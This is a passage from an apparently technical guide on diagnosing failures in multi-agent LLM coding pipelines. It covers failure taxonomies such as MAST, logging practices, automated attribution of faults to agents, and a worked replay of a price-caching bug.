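| Few and agreed in advance | Partial | Moderate | A manager with child agents that take turns on shared code | Experiments for taking turns; reports from Yan and Anthropic for the manager |
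| Known from an existing program or a complete task list | Strong | High | A fixed program as scheduler, with a reviewer for each change | Reports from Atlassian and Sumner |
| Few, with many failures that agents can fix separately | Strong | High | Equals with a shared list and one lock per task | One report, from Carlini |
| Many and still changing, in a program too large for one agent | Strong | High | Planners with workers, shared design documents and a neutral merging agent | Lin's reports, including one comparison of two versions of the same structure |
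| Many | Weak | High | None of the four until the team has built a better test or reduced the project | Inference from experiments in which patches passed alone and failed together |

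## Tracing a failure to its cause

When the merged price service returns 100 after a bulk update to 80, agent B's function looks like the cause because the test called it just before the wrong read. But agent B may have followed its brief exactly. An early mistake in a pipeline often stays hidden until a later agent's work fails, and the agents in between tend to treat what they receive as correct.

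Zeng and colleagues compared three pipelines on 50 Python projects. A developer agent followed by a tester met 49% of the requirements on average, but 28% when a designer agent first wrote a plan. The developer still had the original requirements but apparently followed the plan instead, including its mistakes. Anyone looking only at the finished code would have blamed the developer. The researchers inferred the plan's role from the results and didn't test it by correcting a plan and running the developer again.

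*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) gives a rule for finding where such an error began. A planner, an executor and a critic each answered the same multiple-choice question in turn, and the pipeline saved every answer. Barrak attributes a wrong final answer to the last stage that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If no stage did that, the planner's answer was wrong and neither the executor nor the critic corrected it.

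A coding pipeline can look for the cause of a failure by saving every patch and merged version, then running the same whole-program test on each. A plan can't be tested this way, so someone has to compare it with the requirements.

### What to log

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The exact brief, with any attached files | Did the agent know the rule that its code broke? |
| The commit IDs at the start and end of its work | Was the other agent's change in the code it saw? |
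| Every message, with the times it was sent and read | Did the information arrive before the edit that needed it? |
| The test command and its full output | Did "all tests pass" include a test of the behaviour that failed? |
| Each decision, with its reason | Did the agent follow a requirement or make a guess? |

The time an agent read each message matters because about a third of the messages in the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues were never read. An agent's stated reason for an action is less reliable than the other records because the model produced it when asked for one. It can suggest what to test but doesn't prove why the agent acted.

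To rerun an agent's work, the team also needs the model's name, version and settings, and a copy of the starting data. Ordinary software should write the log, since an agent may leave things out, and should store it outside the supervisor's context.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, the best-known classification of such failures. They built it by closely reading 150 traces (logs of complete runs), then applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general assistance.

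| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
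| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

Human annotators agreed well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a language model labelled the full collection, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.77. The shares also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version of MAST, in which the three groups made up 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. The groups rank in the same order, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

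MAST has no separate category for conflicts between local and global goals. Its three verification modes come closest, because an agent finishes its own part while the result is still wrong. In one example, agents checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. Drifting from the task and ignoring another agent's input can also come from a narrow goal, and including them would bring the total to about a third of failures. That is an upper estimate, because missing information can produce the same behaviour.

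### Whether better models are enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove these failures. Their main evidence is that changing an agent team's instructions and structure raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points with the same model. This shows that design matters, but not how a better model would have performed with the old design. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

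*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models on investigation tasks. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash checked their results incorrectly in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. The problem persists, but part of the gap between failed and successful runs is unavoidable, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it anyway has by definition checked it incorrectly.

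The experiments by Mediratta and colleagues are a better test for coding. Even parallel agents running Claude Opus 4.8 usually produced halves that didn't fit together, although their halves nearly always passed when the agents had the tests. However, the results of Lyu and colleagues suggest that the newer GPT-6.1 Sol checks its own work more thoroughly.

I think the conjecture holds for failures caused by information that an agent doesn't have and can't look up. It is much less certain for verification failures within an agent's own part of the work, where newer models seem to improve.

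### Omitted requirements and other causes

Zeng and colleagues examined 1,000 unmet requirements from their projects and attributed 55.8% to planning, 38.6% to carrying out the plan and 5.7% to verification. The agent overlooked the requirement in half of the planning cases and misunderstood it in most of the others. Of all the unmet requirements, 21.0% failed only because they depended on a faulty feature in another part of the program.

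They conclude that omissions are a bigger problem than coding errors, which is true only if partly finished features count as omissions:

| State of the unmet requirement | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing entirely | 32.4% |
| Partly implemented | 18.1% |
| Implemented incorrectly | 34.1% |
| Blocked by a fault elsewhere | 15.3% |

The low figure for verification also needs careful interpretation. If an agent overlooks a requirement while planning and never compares the finished program with the original request, both planning and verification have failed. Zeng and colleagues assign the case to planning because it came first, whereas MAST can record both failures. This may explain much of the difference between their 5.7% and MAST's 23.5%. A final check against the requirements could still prevent many failures that began in planning.

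Some failures begin outside the agents. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, classified 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from public GitHub projects. They first ask whether the agent, something outside it, or both caused the failure. For example, a tool call may fail repeatedly because the agent ignores the error message or because the external service has changed. The first case needs a limit on retries, and the second needs an updated connection to the service.

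By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures have no counterpart in MAST. Most of the GitHub failures occurred while agents were using tools, whereas the papers emphasised planning and reasoning. This difference may partly reflect what people report, since a broken connection produces an error message and a misunderstood requirement often doesn't.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* identifies another limit of MAST. Three MAST modes, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, assume that the agents share one process, and the paper doesn't find them where each agent has its own context. It adds other failures, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. Subagents with separate contexts fall between these two cases because they still share a supervisor.

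Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. The agents failed to correct mistakes in 94.9% of them and made a faulty group decision in 83.4%. The first figure is unsurprising for debates that ended badly. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because 91.2% of those also contained at least one error.

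Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but agents kept to a mistaken view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Someone tracing a failure should therefore read past the first mistake in the log, since a later agent may have corrected it. The debates used mostly small models, and this comparison left out the coding tasks, so the percentages may not apply to a coding pipeline.

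### Letting a model find the culprit

Finding the cause of a failure by reading logs takes a long time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts took 84 hours to do this for 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

The experts looked for what the researchers call the decisive error. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, let the run continue from there, and call the new run τ′. The error is decisive if

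$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau')=0$$

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The experts judged this by reading the logs, without actually rerunning them.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The models were best at finding the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, which gave the right answer 53.5% of the time. They were best at finding the exact step when they went through the log one step at a time, but they were right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy for the exact step was close to zero.

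Later results are better but still modest. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the same logs, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. Part of this gain comes from averaging the results differently. Zhang and colleagues weighted two sets of logs equally, while *DeFA* pools them, which gives more weight to the shorter and easier set. Pooled, the original 14.2% would be about 16%.

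*StepFinder* (2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) report that their methods find the faulty step more accurately than earlier methods. The second paper's method still finds the responsible agent much more often than the faulty step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested several methods with a small model, and on the longer logs many predictions were more than 30 steps from the error.

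The logs in these tests come from agents answering general questions, not writing software. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels. Its creators inserted one error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known (*ReCast*, 2026). However, inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

For now, a model's answer is useful as a list of places to look. It may also be good enough for spotting trends. In the longer logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, though they were often wrong about individual runs.

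### Replaying the price failure

A coding pipeline has an advantage over these experiments, because it can often rerun the work and test the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Confirm that the expected result follows from the requirements.
2. Reproduce the failure on a clean copy of the merged code.
3. Run the same check on the starting version and with each patch alone.
4. Use the log to find a hand-off that could have prevented the failure.
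5. Replay the affected agent's work with only that hand-off corrected, then classify the cause.

Suppose the shop's owner has asked that any read after a price change return the new price. The answer of 100 is then wrong. If the test reads the price before the update, the merged program gives this answer every time, but the program with only one of the patches never does. The fault therefore comes from combining the patches, and the interference count measures faults of this kind.

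The log might contain these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The supervisor sends both briefs. Both agents start from the same version, and neither brief has a rule about how to change prices. |
| 9:12 | Agent B submits a bulk update that writes directly to the database. |
| 9:15 | Agent A sends B a message: "Every price write must now clear the cache." |
| 9:16 | Agent A submits its patch. |
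| 9:20 | The supervisor merges both patches. |

Agent A sent the message three minutes after agent B had finished. To test whether the timing mattered, the supervisor restarts agent B from the 9:00 version with the same model and brief, but adds A's finished patch. It then merges the result and reruns the failing test.

An agent can produce different code from the same brief, so one successful replay could be due to chance. The supervisor should run both the corrected brief and the original several times. Suppose it runs each five times, and all the corrected runs succeed while all the originals fail. If the correction made no difference, the chance of all five successes falling in the corrected group would be 1 in 252. With three runs of each, it would be 1 in 20.

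The replays can also separate missing information from a misdirected goal:

| Change to agent B's brief | If information was missing | If B knew about the cache but had a misdirected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Add A's finished patch | The price is correct | The price stays wrong, because B's tests check only the database |
| Require every read after a price change to return the new price | The price stays wrong, because B doesn't know about the cache | The price is correct |

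If the program works only when both changes are made, both causes were present. If the owner never said how fresh a price has to be, the requirement is defective. No replay can settle that, so the supervisor has to ask the owner.

In this example, adding A's patch fixes the price, so the cause is missing information. But the supervisor could also have prevented the failure by writing "Change prices only through the existing update function" in B's brief at 9:00, before anybody knew about the cache. By Zhang and colleagues' rule, the supervisor therefore made the earliest decisive error, although the failure appeared in B's code and only after A's patch arrived.

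Choosing the earliest error is a convention, and for repairs it's more useful to ask which correction would prevent the most future failures. Here, adding the sentence to every brief that involves prices would prevent failures beyond this one cache. The team should still repair the code and keep the failing test.

Ten replays require ten agent runs, so they make sense for expensive or recurring failures. Replays are also less reliable if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model since the original run.

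### Measures to watch over time

The gap between local and whole-program pass rates is the most useful number to follow. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the agents' own tests passed 93% of the time, while tests adapted from the original projects passed only 60%. Some adapted tests may have failed because of the adaptation, but a 33-point gap is a strong sign that the agents' own tests missed a lot.

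| Measure | What an increase suggests |
|---|---|
| Share of patches that pass their own tests, minus share of merged versions that pass the whole-program tests | The local tests are missing problems between the parts |
| Interference count per merge | Agents are changing interfaces or shared rules without coordinating |
| Share of messages read only after the recipient's last edit, or never | Information is arriving too late |
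| Share of requirements without a whole-program test | The supervisor is losing requirements while dividing the job |
| Share of correct patches that a later stage breaks | Reviewers or integrators are causing unnecessary changes |
| Share of reported faults still present at release | Agents are finding faults but not repairing them |

The first measure also tends to rise with the number of patches in a version, so a team should compare versions with similar numbers of patches.

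Counting failures by cause also helps, because each cause needs a different remedy. Missing information calls for better hand-offs, misdirected goals for new finishing conditions, and defective requirements for earlier questions to the owner. Small counts vary a lot, however. If a team classifies 20 failures a month, an increase from five to eight in one category could easily be chance.
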